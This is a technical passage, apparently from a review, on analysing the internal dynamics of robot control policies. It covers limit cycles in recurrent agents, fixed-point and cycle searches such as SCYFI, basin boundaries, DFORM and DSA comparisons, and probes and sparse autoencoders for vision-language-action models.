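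The deliberate interventions are stronger evidence. Flipping the sign of every neuron's value at a single moment reversed the robot's direction in every test. Reversing the wheel-angle readings also worked reliably if it lasted about 90 to 150 milliseconds. With the wheels held still, the neurons would have returned to their old values within about a second, and the flip would have had no lasting effect. The lasting change of direction therefore depends on the loop.

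*Neurodynamics in the Sensorimotor Loop* raises an objection to treating a robot and its surroundings as one system. A robot's sensor readings change when the robot moves and when other things move, and nobody can write an update rule for everything that might happen nearby. This matters little for a wheel on a floor but a lot for a robot in a crowd. An analyst can treat the people around the robot as an outside input to the joint system, but then the system's attractors shift with that input, just as a policy's attractors shift with its observations.

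### Limit cycles in maze and game policies

Each Lego wheel has four variables, including its angle and speed, whereas Li and colleagues looked for joint rhythms in policies with hundreds of hidden variables. They used 10-by-10 grid mazes with obstacles in about 30 per cent of the cells, where the agent sees only the 3-by-3 block around it. They also used arcade-style games from Procgen, which generates new levels automatically. The agent sees each game as a 64-by-64 colour image.

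The policies were plain recurrent networks (RNNs), GRUs or Mamba, a newer architecture built from state-space layers. Some learned through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which follows estimated gradients of the reward. Others learned through evolution strategies, which make random changes to the weights and shift them towards the changes that score well. Each agent faced the same maze or level several times in a row, so it could use what it had learned in earlier episodes.

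Li and colleagues write the joint state as x = (s, h). Between goals, both parts follow their usual update rules. At a goal, s resets to the start, while h continues without a reset. The closed loops described in the first section appeared with all three architectures and both training methods. The hidden state returned to within about 0.00001 of its starting value after each episode, so the loops are not an artifact of plotting hundreds of dimensions in two.

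To test whether the loops attract nearby states, Li and colleagues used the pairs of nearly identical runs described in the previous section. They call the resulting average the finite-time Lyapunov indicator. If δ is the gap between the two runs, it is

λ = (1/K) Σ log(δ(t+k+1) / δ(t+k)), for k from 0 to K − 1

(Li and colleagues divide by K − 1, which makes almost no difference with K = 1,000.) A negative λ means the gap shrank, as it generally did in trained networks but not in untrained ones.

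The intermediate gaps cancel in this sum, so λ is log(δ(t+K)/δ(t))/K. With λ = −0.1, the gap should shrink by a factor of about 10⁴³ in 1,000 steps, but in a computer it stops shrinking when it reaches the size of the rounding errors. The calculated λ is then still negative, but too close to zero. Scaling the gap back up to its original size every few steps, and adding up the logarithms of the gap ratios between rescalings, avoids this problem.

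### Why a closed loop proves little

A system with no rhythm of its own can pass both of these tests if its input is rhythmic. For example, when the input u(t) to the smoothing filter x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + 0.1 u(t) alternates between +1 and −1, the filter settles into a closed loop, alternating between +0.053 and −0.053. Deviations from this loop shrink by 10 per cent per step, so the indicator λ is negative, at −0.105.

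Li and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the network's hidden state never leaves some region, and that whenever two hidden states in that region receive the same observation, the distance between them shrinks to at most c times its previous value, where c is below 1. If the observations repeat every T steps, the distance shrinks to at most c^T times its previous value each period, so every starting state in the region converges to the same periodic path. An agent that repeats its route receives repeating observations, so the hidden state of any recurrent network that contracts in this way will settle into a loop.

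Li and colleagues present the theorem as an explanation of the loops, and it may well be one. It also means that finding a loop shows little more than that the agent repeats itself and that small deviations in its network's state die out. The comparison with untrained networks doesn't change this, because an untrained network with small enough weights also contracts and would trace loops if it received repeating observations.

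The indicator doesn't test the feedback through the maze either. A tiny change in the hidden state will rarely alter which of the four moves the policy picks. If the moves stay the same, both runs receive identical observations, and λ measures only how the network responds to a fixed series of inputs. Larger pushes to the hidden state are more informative. In the examples Li and colleagues show, agents mostly returned to their loops afterwards, as the quadruped did in the previous section. In two games, Bossfight and Bigfish, the state took much longer to settle, which Li and colleagues attribute to the enemies and fish, whose movements the agent doesn't fully control. They also say that the observation stream was otherwise unchanged after a push. If they replayed recorded observations, these tests leave out the feedback as well.

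They also tried to check whether the theorem's condition holds. At 50 points on one maze agent's loop, they calculated the eigenvalues of the hidden-state dynamics with the observations left out, and all of them indicated decay. This isn't enough, because a system can be stable at every point of a cycle and still unstable over the whole cycle. Suppose that deviations x and y follow one rule on odd steps and another on even steps:

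odd: x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + 2 y(t), y(t+1) = 0.5 y(t)

even: x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t), y(t+1) = 2 x(t) + 0.5 y(t)

Each rule's only eigenvalue is 0.5, yet alternating the rules multiplies some deviations by about 4.5 every two steps. A formal proof of contraction, which a later section describes, has to rule out such growth.

### Replaying the observations

Li and colleagues anticipated the objection that the restarts alone cause the loops. To answer it, they

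1. recorded one period of observations and actions from an agent that had settled on a route;
2. started the network from 100,000 random hidden states and fed each copy the recorded observations over and over for 1,000 steps;
3. discarded the copies that hadn't settled into a periodic path;
4. kept a path only if the network chose the recorded action at every step.

Most of the periodic paths failed the last step, and Li and colleagues call these failed paths ghost orbits. They are stable during the replay, but in the real maze their actions would lead the agent somewhere else, and the observations that sustain them would stop. The paths that passed lay in a few tight clusters. Li and colleagues conclude that the cycles are learned structures, not artefacts of the restarts.

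The filter removes loops that couldn't sustain themselves. But a policy without memory that walks the same route every time would also choose the recorded action at every step. Passing the filter therefore shows that a path is consistent with the route, but doesn't show whether the agent needs memory to stay on it.

The ghost orbits are the more interesting result because they show that the network can store something for as long as the observations repeat. By the theorem, a network that contracted everywhere would have settled into the same path from all 100,000 starting states. But the same observations led to many different stable paths, so the hidden state must determine which path the network follows. This is the counterpart, for a repeating input, of bistability under a constant input, and a smoothing filter can't do it. However, the random starting states may include many that a real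 agent never reaches, so the number of paths is weak evidence of how much the agent remembers in practice.

### What the position of a loop encodes

Li and colleagues then asked whether similar routes have similar loops. They turned each route into a picture that is brightest along the path and fades with distance from it, and summarised each loop by its centre, the average of its hidden states. They compared the two using canonical correlation analysis. This method finds a direction in the hidden-state space and a direction in the picture space along which the data correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

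With 20,000 routes per setting, the correlations stayed above 0.7 for all ten pairs of directions they examined. The distances between loops also correlated with the distances between routes, at 0.95 for a Mamba policy in mazes, 0.85 for a Mamba policy in the game Jumper and 0.75 for a GRU in the same game. Changing the distance measure or how quickly the pictures fade made little difference.

As a control, Li and colleagues generated random hidden states and adjusted each one so that the network's output layer would choose the same action as the trained agent. The correlations collapsed after three directions. They describe this control as an untrained network, but their procedure draws fresh noise at every step, so no state depends on the one before it or on what the agent saw. Averaging these states over a loop cancels most of the noise and leaves little except how often each action occurred.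 With four possible moves, only three of those frequencies are independent, which would be enough to explain the collapse after three directions.

This control shows that choosing the right actions isn't enough to produce the alignment, but it doesn't show that training is necessary. A better control would feed the agents' real observations to an untrained network whose memory fades. Different routes produce different observations, so even that network's average state should partly reflect the route. How much of the alignment it would reproduce is an open question.

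The state-injection test from the first section is useful because it changes the hidden state and shows how the behaviour responds. Injecting only the directions that correlated best with the route worked as well as copying a successful agent's whole hidden state. In both cases, agents most often settled on their best route after about 50 steps instead of about 250.

This is the best evidence in the study that the policy stores the route in its hidden state and uses it. It fits the replay result, since an injected state could select one of several stable paths. It doesn't establish Li and colleagues' claim that the other directions are irrelevant, because they randomised those directions only once, at the start, and the network may have erased the noise within a few steps. They also ran this test only on a GRU trained by evolution strategies in the mazes.

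The test is weaker evidence that the cycling itself matters. A single hidden state was enough to transfer the route, and the correlated directions came from the centres of the loops, which contain no information about the motion around them. A policy that stored its route as a constant set of numbers and took its timing from the maze could produce the same result.

Because all of these tasks restart, it is hard to tell where the rhythm comes from. An experimenter could find out by holding the agent at the start for a varying number of steps after each restart. If the hidden state stops changing during the wait, the agent's movement through the maze drives the loop. If the hidden state keeps cycling while the observation stays constant, the network has its own rhythm, unlike any of the Lego robot's neurons.

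## Scaling the analysis to large recurrent networks

The basic search for fixed points still runs on a recurrent policy with hundreds of state variables, but at that size it's much harder to know whether the search has found them all.

Random starting states become less useful as the number of state variables grows. A basin of attraction is the set of states from which a network reaches a particular attractor. Suppose one basin is a box that covers 90 per cent of the range of every state variable. With two variables, the box fills 81 per cent of the state space, but with 128 it fills only about 0.00014 per cent, so random starts would almost never land in it. The analyst then has to rely on starts from states the network has visited.

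The results are also harder to interpret. Nobody can visualize 128 dimensions directly. Neuron 5 in one network also has no particular relation to neuron 5 in another, so two networks that work the same way can look completely different when compared neuron by neuron.

### What a plot of principal components hides

Many researchers compare networks by simulating them, plotting the states on the first few principal components and looking for attractors. *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (Chen, Vedovati and colleagues, 2025) calls this method insightful but only qualitative, and points out that it misses saddles, which forward simulation can't find.

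A plot of the leading principal components can also omit something the policy depends on, because principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, not by their effect on behaviour. Suppose a walking policy's hidden state oscillates with an amplitude of 10 in two directions and stores a left or right turn as +0.5 or −0.5 in a third. The variances are 50, 50 and 0.25, so a plot of the first two components shows 99.75 per cent of the variance, but the loop looks the same whether the robot is about to turn left or right.

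Under a constant observation, a deterministic network always continues in the same way from a given state. So if two curves in the plot meet and then separate, the plotted components leave out information that affects what happens next. The analyst can add components until the plotted values predict their own next values well, although a rarely used memory may still be missing.

### Counting the regions of a ReLU network

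A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is below a threshold, and otherwise outputs the amount by which the input exceeds the threshold. While the set of active units (those above threshold) stays the same, the network is linear, so an analyst can assume a set and solve one system of linear equations for a candidate fixed point. The candidate is a fixed point of the actual network only if it activates exactly the units assumed to be active.

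Each on/off pattern of the network's units corresponds to a region of the state space. A network with 128 units has 2¹²⁸ patterns, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, far too many to try one by one.

Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, show that most of these patterns are irrelevant when the recurrent weight matrix has low rank. Their networks follow

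τ dx/dt = −x + Jφ(x)

where x holds the activity of the units, φ applies the ReLU to each and J is the matrix of recurrent weights. If J has rank 2, it is the product of a 128-by-2 matrix M and a 2-by-128 matrix Nᵀ. The recurrent connections can then push the state only within a plane. Any part of the state outside the plane decays to zero, so every fixed point lies in the plane. Writing x = Mz gives a system with just two variables:

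τ dz/dt = −z + Nᵀφ(Mz)

Each unit's threshold is a straight line in this plane, with the unit on to one side of the line and off to the other. The number of regions is therefore at most the number of pieces that 128 lines can cut a plane into. With no lines, there is one piece. The nth line crosses at most n − 1 earlier lines, which divide it into at most n sections, and each section splits one piece in two. The maximum is therefore 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 128) = 8,257.

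For rank R and N units, the general bound is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(N, r) for r from 0 to R. It rises quickly with the rank:

| Rank of the recurrent weights | Maximum number of regions, 128 units |
|---|---|
| 1 | 129 |
| 2 | 8,257 |
| 3 | 349,633 |
| 5 | about 276 million |
| 10 | about 250 trillion |
| 128 (full rank) | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

The search also has to find out which 8,257 patterns occur. For rank 2, the algorithm by Pals and colleagues does the following:

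1. For each of the 8,128 pairs of units, solve two equations to find where their lines cross.
2. Work out which other units are on at that point, and combine them with the four possible on/off settings of the pair. This gives the patterns of the four regions that meet there.
3. Remove duplicates.
4. For each remaining pattern, solve two equations for the fixed point.
5. Keep the solution if it lies in the region it came from.

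That makes at most 16,385 pairs of equations, which an ordinary computer can solve in seconds. If the equations for a region have no unique solution, the region may contain a continuous line of fixed points, which can store a continuous quantity. The method assumes that no three lines meet at a point and no two are parallel. Pals and colleagues consider exceptions unlikely in trained networks and explain how to handle them.

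The method was applied to a 60-unit, rank-2 network that had learned to remember an angle. The network received one of eight angles for 25 steps and had to keep reporting it for the next 100. It used an approximate ring attractor, a ring of states along which the network moves very little. The exact search found 17 separate fixed points. These could be eight attractors, eight saddles between them and a repelling point in the middle, but other combinations are possible.

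The memory works as a ring if the state hardly drifts during the task, as with the slow points in Sussillo and Barak's averaging network. Even a complete list of fixed points doesn't show how fast the state drifts.

The exact search is of limited use for policies because ordinary training rarely produces a weight matrix of exactly rank 2 unless the designer imposes that rank. An analyst could replace the weights with their best low-rank approximation, check that the robot still behaves the same way, and search the simplified network. The results would be good starting points for a search in the original network, but the guarantee of completeness would apply only to the simplified one.

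The amount of computation can also rise for reasons other than rank. Pals and colleagues fitted a 512-unit, rank-3 network to human EEG recordings, using units with two thresholds each. The bound for that network is about 178 million regions. Changing the constant observation shifts the boundaries between regions, so each observation needs a new search. The method also finds only fixed points, and a search for cycles would have to cover many more possibilities. If the 128-unit network runs in discrete steps, a cycle of period 3 could pass through any sequence of three regions, which gives over 500 billion combinations.

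### SCYFI: a faster search without a guarantee

Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, avoid listing the regions. Their algorithm, SCYFI (Searcher for Cycles and Fixed points), works on ReLU networks of the form

z(t+1) = Az(t) + W max(z(t), 0) + b

where A is a diagonal matrix. The algorithm guesses a region, solves for its fixed point and checks whether the solution lies there. If it doesn't, SCYFI jumps to the region where the solution does lie and tries again. After a fixed number of failures, it restarts from a new random region.

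A single unit shows how the jump works. Take

z(t+1) = 0.5 z(t) − max(z(t), 0) + 1

If SCYFI starts with the unit off, the equation is z = 0.5z + 1, so z = 2. But the unit is on at z = 2, so this is not a fixed point of the network. SCYFI then switches the unit on and solves z = −0.5z + 1, which gives z ≈ 0.67. The unit is on at this value, so it is a fixed point. To find a cycle of k steps, SCYFI tries a sequence of k regions and solves for a state that returns to itself after passing through them.

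In networks with two variables, the typical number of guesses SCYFI needed to find a cycle grew roughly in proportion to the cycle's length, while the number for an exhaustive search grows exponentially. Eisenmann and colleagues also built larger networks around one known fixed point. The effort needed to find that point depended on the network's eigenvalues, but in cases they consider reasonable, it grew polynomially with the number of variables, or more slowly.

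SCYFI finds every fixed point and cycle if it runs long enough, but no general bound on that time is known. According to Pals and colleagues, the search provably takes linear time when the norms of A and W sum to at most 1. If the sum is below 1, any two states move closer together at every step. The network then has a single fixed point and no cycles, and ordinary simulation would find that point, so the linear-time proof mostly covers cases where SCYFI isn't needed.

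In harder cases, SCYFI can miss fixed points. Pals and colleagues ran it 20 times on their 60-unit network, allowing as many matrix inversions as their exact method used, and it generally missed some of the 17 fixed points. It also failed to find all 17 in a similar 128-unit network within the time they allowed. They suspect different random starts kept leading to the same few regions. Starting only from regions that a low-rank network can reach improved the results. Combining SCYFI with this restriction may be the best option when a network has few enough reachable regions to list but too many to solve.

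SCYFI is most useful for long cycles. Eisenmann and colleagues trained a network with six state variables and 20 ReLU units to reproduce the voltage of a rodent brain cell. The 20 units have about a million on/off patterns, but with only six state variables the counting formula allows at most 60,460 of them, so an exhaustive search for fixed points would be feasible. SCYFI also found a stable cycle of 39 steps that corresponds to the cell's regular spikes. An exhaustive search for cycles of that length would be infeasible because there are too many sequences of 39 regions to try.

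Eisenmann and colleagues also ran SCYFI at successive points in training and found that sudden jumps in the error coincided with bifurcations. In the voltage network, one jump happened when a structure in the state space moved off to infinity, as the fixed point u/(1 − w) of the one-variable map does when w approaches 1. The network's state then diverged, and the network lost the behaviour it had learned. They prove that the training gradient grows without limit at this kind of bifurcation.

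A small weight update can remove an attractor, so a list of attractors applies only to the version of the network that the analyst searched. If a developer fine-tunes the policy afterwards, the analyst has to repeat the search.

### Finding the boundary between two basins

How easily a disturbance moves the state from one attractor to another depends on where the boundary between their basins lies, which a list of attractors doesn't show. For the bistable neuron from earlier, with w = 2, the boundary is the repelling fixed point. With no input, both attractors are 1.92 away from it. With a constant input of 0.4, the lower attractor is at −1.35 and the boundary is at −0.46, only 0.89 away, so a smaller push can switch the neuron from the lower attractor to the upper one.

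In larger networks, the boundary is usually the stable manifold of a saddle, meaning the set of all states that converge to the saddle. Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, compute it as follows:

1. Use SCYFI to find the saddle.
2. In the saddle's own region, where the network is linear, take the flat surface spanned by the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have a magnitude below 1.
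3. Choose random points on this surface and run the network backwards from them until they enter neighbouring regions.
4. Fit a flat or curved piece of surface to the points in each new region.
5. Repeat from the new pieces until the surface stops spreading or the algorithm reaches its limit.

Running the network backwards works only if each state has exactly one predecessor. Many ReLU networks don't meet this condition. With the rule h(t+1) = max(0, Wh(t) + b), for example, every negative input to a unit becomes zero, so different states can lead to the same next state. Eisenmann and colleagues use networks with an extra linear term and add a training penalty that favours invertibility. Applying the penalty to only 1 per cent of the regions made almost the whole network invertible. But an auditor usually receives a finished policy, and retraining it with the penalty would produce a different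 policy.

One test used a network with 15 state variables, six of which pass through a ReLU, trained on a two-choice decision task. It had an attractor for each choice, at distances of 0.34 and 0.32 from the boundary. Eisenmann and colleagues interpret the similar distances as meaning that the network gives the two choices about equal weight. The distances suggest that both decisions are about equally hard to disturb once made, but how often the network makes each choice also depends on its starting state and input.

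The largest network described has 25 state variables, again with six ReLUs, and reproduces recordings from another brain cell. Its resting state is 1.2 from the boundary between rest and spiking, while its 38-step spiking cycle is 2.3 away at the nearest point. A smaller disturbance can therefore start the model spiking than can return it to rest.

These distances depend on how the hidden variables are scaled. Doubling the scale of one variable and halving the weights applied to it would change the distances but not the behaviour. For a robot, it's more informative to divide the distance by the size of the disturbances to the hidden state during normal operation.

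The computed boundaries are also approximate. Eisenmann and colleagues check them by comparing how close points on the boundary come to the saddle with how close random points come. A perfect score is 1, and the decision network scored 0.95 and the 25-variable network 0.76. The method can't construct the fractal boundaries that chaos produces, and it misses any boundary whose saddle SCYFI didn't find. In the worst case, each additional ReLU doubles the work, although trained networks tend to use far fewer regions than they could. Plotting a boundary isn't much of a check either, because a plot can distort its shape. The decision network's boundary looks folded in three dimensions partly because the plot leaves out the other 12.

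### Aligning a large system with a small one

Chen and colleagues' method, DFORM, doesn't depend on ReLUs. It treats each system as a field of arrows that show how the state moves from every point. It trains a neural network to bend and stretch one system's state space, smoothly and reversibly, so that its arrows line up with the other's.

At each sampled point, the training loss is proportional to 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the transformed arrow and the target arrow. DFORM minimises this loss from the first system to the second and back. If all the arrows line up, the two systems have the same number and types of fixed points and limit cycles. If they don't, the average cosine measures how similar the two systems are.

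DFORM can also locate fixed points and limit cycles in a large system. The analyst aligns the system with a small template, finds the fixed points or cycles in the template, and maps them back. This is particularly useful for limit cycles whose period is unknown, and for those that repel the state in some directions, which simulation can't find. On networks fitted to human brain scans, DFORM found limit cycles that agreed well with an earlier numerical analysis.

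By default, DFORM ignores speed. The vector fields of dx/dt = −x and dx/dt = −0.1x point in the same direction everywhere, so DFORM treats the two systems as a perfect match, although the state decays ten times faster in the first. If a robot must remember a cue for five seconds, this difference could decide whether its policy works. Analysts should measure time constants separately.

A low score can mean that the systems differ or that training failed to find a good transformation. A high average score can hide a mismatch in a small area around a saddle. The best check is to run the original network from the states that DFORM identifies. For a policy that updates in discrete steps, the analyst can use the change in state over one step as the arrow, as long as the steps are small. This would be misleading for the neuron that alternates between +1.92 and −1.92, because its state jumps across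 the fixed point instead of moving smoothly.

### When two networks have the same dynamics

Mathematicians call two update rules f and g topologically conjugate if there is a continuous, reversible relabelling φ of states such that

φ(f(x)) = g(φ(x))

When two systems are conjugate, taking a step and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling and then taking a step. Conjugate systems have the same number of fixed points and attractors, and their cycles have the same periods.

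Conjugate systems don't necessarily have the same time constants. For example, the maps x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) and x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) are conjugate, but their time constants are 1.4 and 9.5 steps. The relabelling φ raises the size of x to the power 0.152 and keeps its sign, which works because 0.5 to the power 0.152 is 0.9. If φ and its inverse are also smooth, the eigenvalues at matching fixed points have to agree, so these two maps are not smoothly conjugate.

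Finding φ directly is rarely practical, so another family of methods uses the Koopman operator. Instead of following the state, this operator acts on measurements of the state. Given a measurement, it returns the value that the measurement will have one step later. It is linear even if the network isn't, because the forecast of a sum of two measurements is the sum of their forecasts. For example, take

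x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t)

y(t+1) = 0.5 y(t) + x(t)²

The second equation is nonlinear, but x² can be treated as a third measurement, which is multiplied by 0.81 at each step. Together, x, y and x² follow an exact linear rule. Most systems need infinitely many measurements for an exact linear rule, so in practice analysts use a finite approximation.

Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), introduced in 2023, compares two such approximations. Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025), in *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, describe its steps:

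1. Record each network's states and join each state with several earlier ones into a longer list.
2. Reduce the lists to the r strongest patterns of variation.
3. For each network, fit a matrix that predicts the next values of these patterns from the current ones.
4. Rotate or reflect one matrix to match the other as closely as possible, and report the remaining difference.

The distance is the smallest value of ‖A₁ − CA₂Cᵀ‖ over all rotations and reflections C, where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

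Setting r too low discards real dynamics, and setting it too high adds noise. The faster version sets r using a threshold from random matrix theory. Behrad and colleagues tested this threshold on 128 noisy signals generated from a chaotic system with three variables, and it recovered the correct r at moderate noise levels. They also sped up the search for C. Earlier versions restored C to an exact rotation or reflection after every update, which can take most of the running time. The faster version offers three alternatives, one of which replaces this constraint with a penalty.

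Behrad and colleagues report that the fast version was quicker than conventional dynamical methods in every scenario they tried. It gave the same result when they deformed a ring attractor without breaking it, and it detected the change when they turned the ring into a line.

### How the comparison can go wrong

DSA can give a large distance between conjugate systems. For example, the maps with factors of 0.5 and 0.9 are conjugate, but their distance is 0.4. This distance is arguably useful because it reflects a real difference in memory.

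A more serious problem is that the fitted matrix depends on the recordings as well as the network. For example, suppose a linear network has two variables that shrink by factors of 0.9 and 0.5, ignoring the earlier states for simplicity. Step 2 rescales the data so that the patterns have equal variance and no correlation. If the two variables are uncorrelated in the recordings, the fitted matrix has 0.9 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If they have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, rescaling adds an off-diagonal entry of about −0.53, which no rotation can remove. The distance between these two recordings of the same network is 0.42. A different network, with factors of 0.9 and 0.1 and uncorrelated variables, is closer to the first recording, at a distance of 0.40.

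DSA can also fail to distinguish different dynamics. If an analyst records the bistable neuron only after it has settled at +1.92 or −1.92, the state no longer changes, so the best linear fit multiplies it by 1. An accumulator without input gives the same fit, so the DSA distance between the two is zero, even though the neuron stores one bit and the accumulator stores a continuous value. Recording the movement towards the attractors, or using a range of inputs, may distinguish them.

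Comparing eigenvalues instead of whole matrices would fix the error in the two-variable example. Both recordings give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.5, because a linear change of coordinates doesn't alter them. But two systems with the same eigenvalues can respond very differently to a disturbance, so this comparison would not distinguish the earlier example of temporary growth from a system in which both variables simply fade.

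A sensible baseline is the distance between two sets of recordings of the same policy, taken from different runs. A distance between two policies means little unless it is clearly larger than this baseline. The analyst should also place the robots in the same situations, so that differences in the recordings are more likely to come from the policies.

Chen and colleagues also object that DSA compares linear approximations and usually can't recover the actual relabelling between the two systems. DFORM produces a relabelling, but it needs the update rules. DSA needs only recordings, so it can compare a network with a brain or with a policy whose weights are secret.

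### Which methods work on robot policies

The tests of these methods mostly involve systems that are simpler than a robot policy, or at least very different from one:

| Method | What it needs | Tests so far | GRU or LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | Recorded states | Trained policies, including simulated quadrupeds | Yes |
| Exact low-rank search | Weights, ReLU-type units, low rank | Memory network with 60 units; similar network with 128 | No |
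| SCYFI | Weights, ReLU-type units | Memory networks, models of brain cells | No |
| Basin boundaries | Weights, ReLU-type units, invertibility | Decision network, brain-cell model with 25 variables | No |
| DFORM | Update rule, small steps | Synthetic systems, models of brain scans | In principle |
| Fast DSA | Recorded states | Synthetic systems, recurrent networks | Yes |

Apart from principal components, the methods in the table have been developed and tested outside robot control. Some test networks learned tasks, such as remembering an angle or making a choice, but their outputs didn't move a body that then changed their inputs. The methods also describe a network under fixed inputs or along given recordings, so an analyst has to examine the closed loop separately.

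GRUs and LSTMs multiply the state by smooth gates, so they have no linear regions to count. One possible workaround is to train a ReLU network to imitate the policy's recorded hidden states, run SCYFI on that network, and start the basic search in the real policy from each fixed point SCYFI finds. This would expose fixed points that exist only in the ReLU network, but wouldn't reveal fixed points of the policy that the ReLU network lacks.

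Mamba policies are easier to analyze in one respect, because they can't have two attractors under a constant observation unless that observation includes the policy's own previous action. Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) describe models of this type as essentially linear recurrent networks with gates controlled by the input. If the observation is constant, the gates in a Mamba layer eventually become constant too, and each state variable follows the one-variable linear map with a factor between 0 and 1. Each layer then settles at a single fixed point once the layer below it has settled. The analyst can read off the factors for each observation of interest and convert them into time constants instead of searching for attractors.

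## Analysing transformer policies, which carry no recurrent state

Many of the largest robot policies are transformers, which have no hidden state for a fixed-point search to explore. A transformer turns its input into a list of vectors called tokens, one for each patch of the camera image, word of the instruction or upcoming action. Each layer updates each token using information from other tokens, and the last layer's output gives the actions. At the next observation, the calculation normally starts from scratch.

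A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy, usually a transformer, that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, for example, combines a backbone trained on images and text with a smaller, 18-layer action expert, which starts from random noise and refines it into actions over ten steps. This refinement is itself a small dynamical system, but it starts from fresh noise at every observation, so it carries no state from one observation to the next. Analysts comparing two runs should use the same noise in both, or random differences could look like effects of what happened earlier.

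### Where the past can enter

A VLA can still depend on the past through a window of earlier frames, stored activations, actions it has already committed to, or the scene itself.

A transformer policy's context window is a form of frame stacking, so its length limits how long an observation can affect the network's output. Suppose a policy receives its last 8 frames, at 10 frames a second, and a lamp flashes in one frame. The flash stays in the window for that step and the next seven, so it can affect the output for 0.7 seconds and leaves the window at 0.8 seconds. To test this, the analyst gives two copies of the policy different histories, followed by identical observations. If the robot's behaviour still depends on the history after 0.8 seconds, the memory lies outside the network.

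The limit depends on what counts as an observation. A window that keeps only every fifth frame reaches back 3.5 seconds. If the input includes the policy's previous action, that action must be identical in both copies too.

Stored activations can extend the limit much further. In each layer, tokens exchange information through vectors called keys and values, which software often caches to save computation. If the software recalculates the whole window at every step, the 0.8-second limit holds. If it reuses cached vectors, a frame's second-layer vectors contain information from the seven frames before it, its third-layer vectors from another seven, and so on. With 18 layers, a frame can affect the output up to 18 × 7 = 126 frames later, or 12.6 seconds, even though the window holds only 8 frames. The cache then acts as a hidden state, so the analyst should include it in the state vector and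 try clearing it during a run.

Most VLAs also output a block of actions at once. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes blocks of 8 actions for OpenVLA-OFT, 16 for GR00T N1.5 and 50 for π0.5 and SmolVLA. The robot may execute all or only part of the block before the policy receives a new observation. LingBot-VLA, one of the models in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, outputs 50 actions, of which the robot executes 10.

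The scene also stores information. A policy that receives only the current image can still act on the fact that it has picked up the cup, because the image shows the cup in the gripper. The analyst can check for this by putting the arm and all the objects in the same positions after two different histories.

### Action blocks that look like lag or hysteresis

A policy with no memory might move a robot right when a sensor reading is above zero and left when it is below, sampling the sensor once every ten steps and repeating the chosen action in between. If the reading rises by 0.01 per step, the robot switches direction up to nine steps late, at a reading between 0 and 0.09. If the reading falls at the same rate, the robot switches between 0 and −0.09. A plot of action against reading therefore shows a gap of up to 0.18 between the two switching points, close to the 0.2 that the smoothing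 filter from earlier produces at the same rate.

Slowing the sweep tenfold cuts the gap to at most 0.018. This rules out hysteresis but not a filter, because a filter's gap would shrink in the same proportion. A sudden jump in the reading can distinguish a filter from the block policy. The filter's output starts to change immediately and keeps changing gradually, while the block policy doesn't respond for up to nine steps and then switches completely. Running the block policy with one action per observation should remove the gap.

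Blocks can also help a decision last much longer than the block itself. Suppose a robot starts centred in front of an obstacle and goes right if its sideways position, plus a uniform random error of up to 5 centimetres either way, is above zero. Each action moves it 1 centimetre. If it looks after every action, then after one step to the right it has a 40 per cent chance of turning back. If it executes ten actions before looking again, it is by then 10 centimetres to the right, and the error is too small to reverse its direction. The robot's position now stores the decision, but only because the block moved it far enough. Shortening the block could make the robot switch back and forth, which someone might mistake for evidence that the network had lost a memory.

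### Linear probes

Most research on the internals of VLAs studies what their activations represent. The simplest tool is a linear probe. The analyst records the activation vector x at one layer and token over many time steps, and labels each vector with a fact such as whether the gripper holds the bowl. Training finds the weights w and constant b for which the score w·x + b best predicts the label. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the analyst tests the probe's accuracy on episodes left out of training. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.5.

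A high probe score doesn't show that the policy uses the probed direction. Suppose two activations p and q are always equal, and the next layer computes the action as 2p − q. A probe on q predicts the action perfectly, yet raising q alone makes the action smaller. If the next layer instead used only p, a probe on q would predict the action just as well, but changing q would not affect the action.

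Some of the probes' accuracy may also come from the input. On a physical robot, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* compared probes on a trained π0.5 with probes on an untrained copy. In the action expert, probes scored at least 0.997 on the trained model and 0.51 on the untrained copy. In the backbone, they scored 0.998 on the trained model but still reached 0.87 on the untrained copy, because even random layers pass on some of the image and the joint readings.

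Probes can read information about an instruction from a VLA's activations even when that information has a limited effect on its behaviour. Grant and colleagues ran five VLAs mainly on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. Probes on the late layers identified the type of instruction with over 99 per cent accuracy. Yet π0.5 completed the task in 96.7 per cent of 30 trials when told not to do it, compared with 86.7 per cent under the normal instruction.

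Grant and colleagues conclude that the models use the instruction only when the scene leaves the goal unclear. The OpenVLA-OFT results fit this, as the model still succeeded 96 per cent of the time on the object tasks when the instruction was empty. But on the same tasks, π0.5 fell from 91 to 31.6 per cent and SmolVLA from 89.2 per cent to zero. Either these two models need the instruction for the object tasks, or an empty instruction disrupts their behaviour because it is unlike their training data.

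### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what the analyst has labelled. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Its training data are activation vectors alone, and it learns to rebuild each one from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, called features:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. Training minimises |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ with each uᵢ kept at length 1, and a larger λ leaves fewer features active. Other versions keep the 64 or so largest fᵢ and set the rest to zero.

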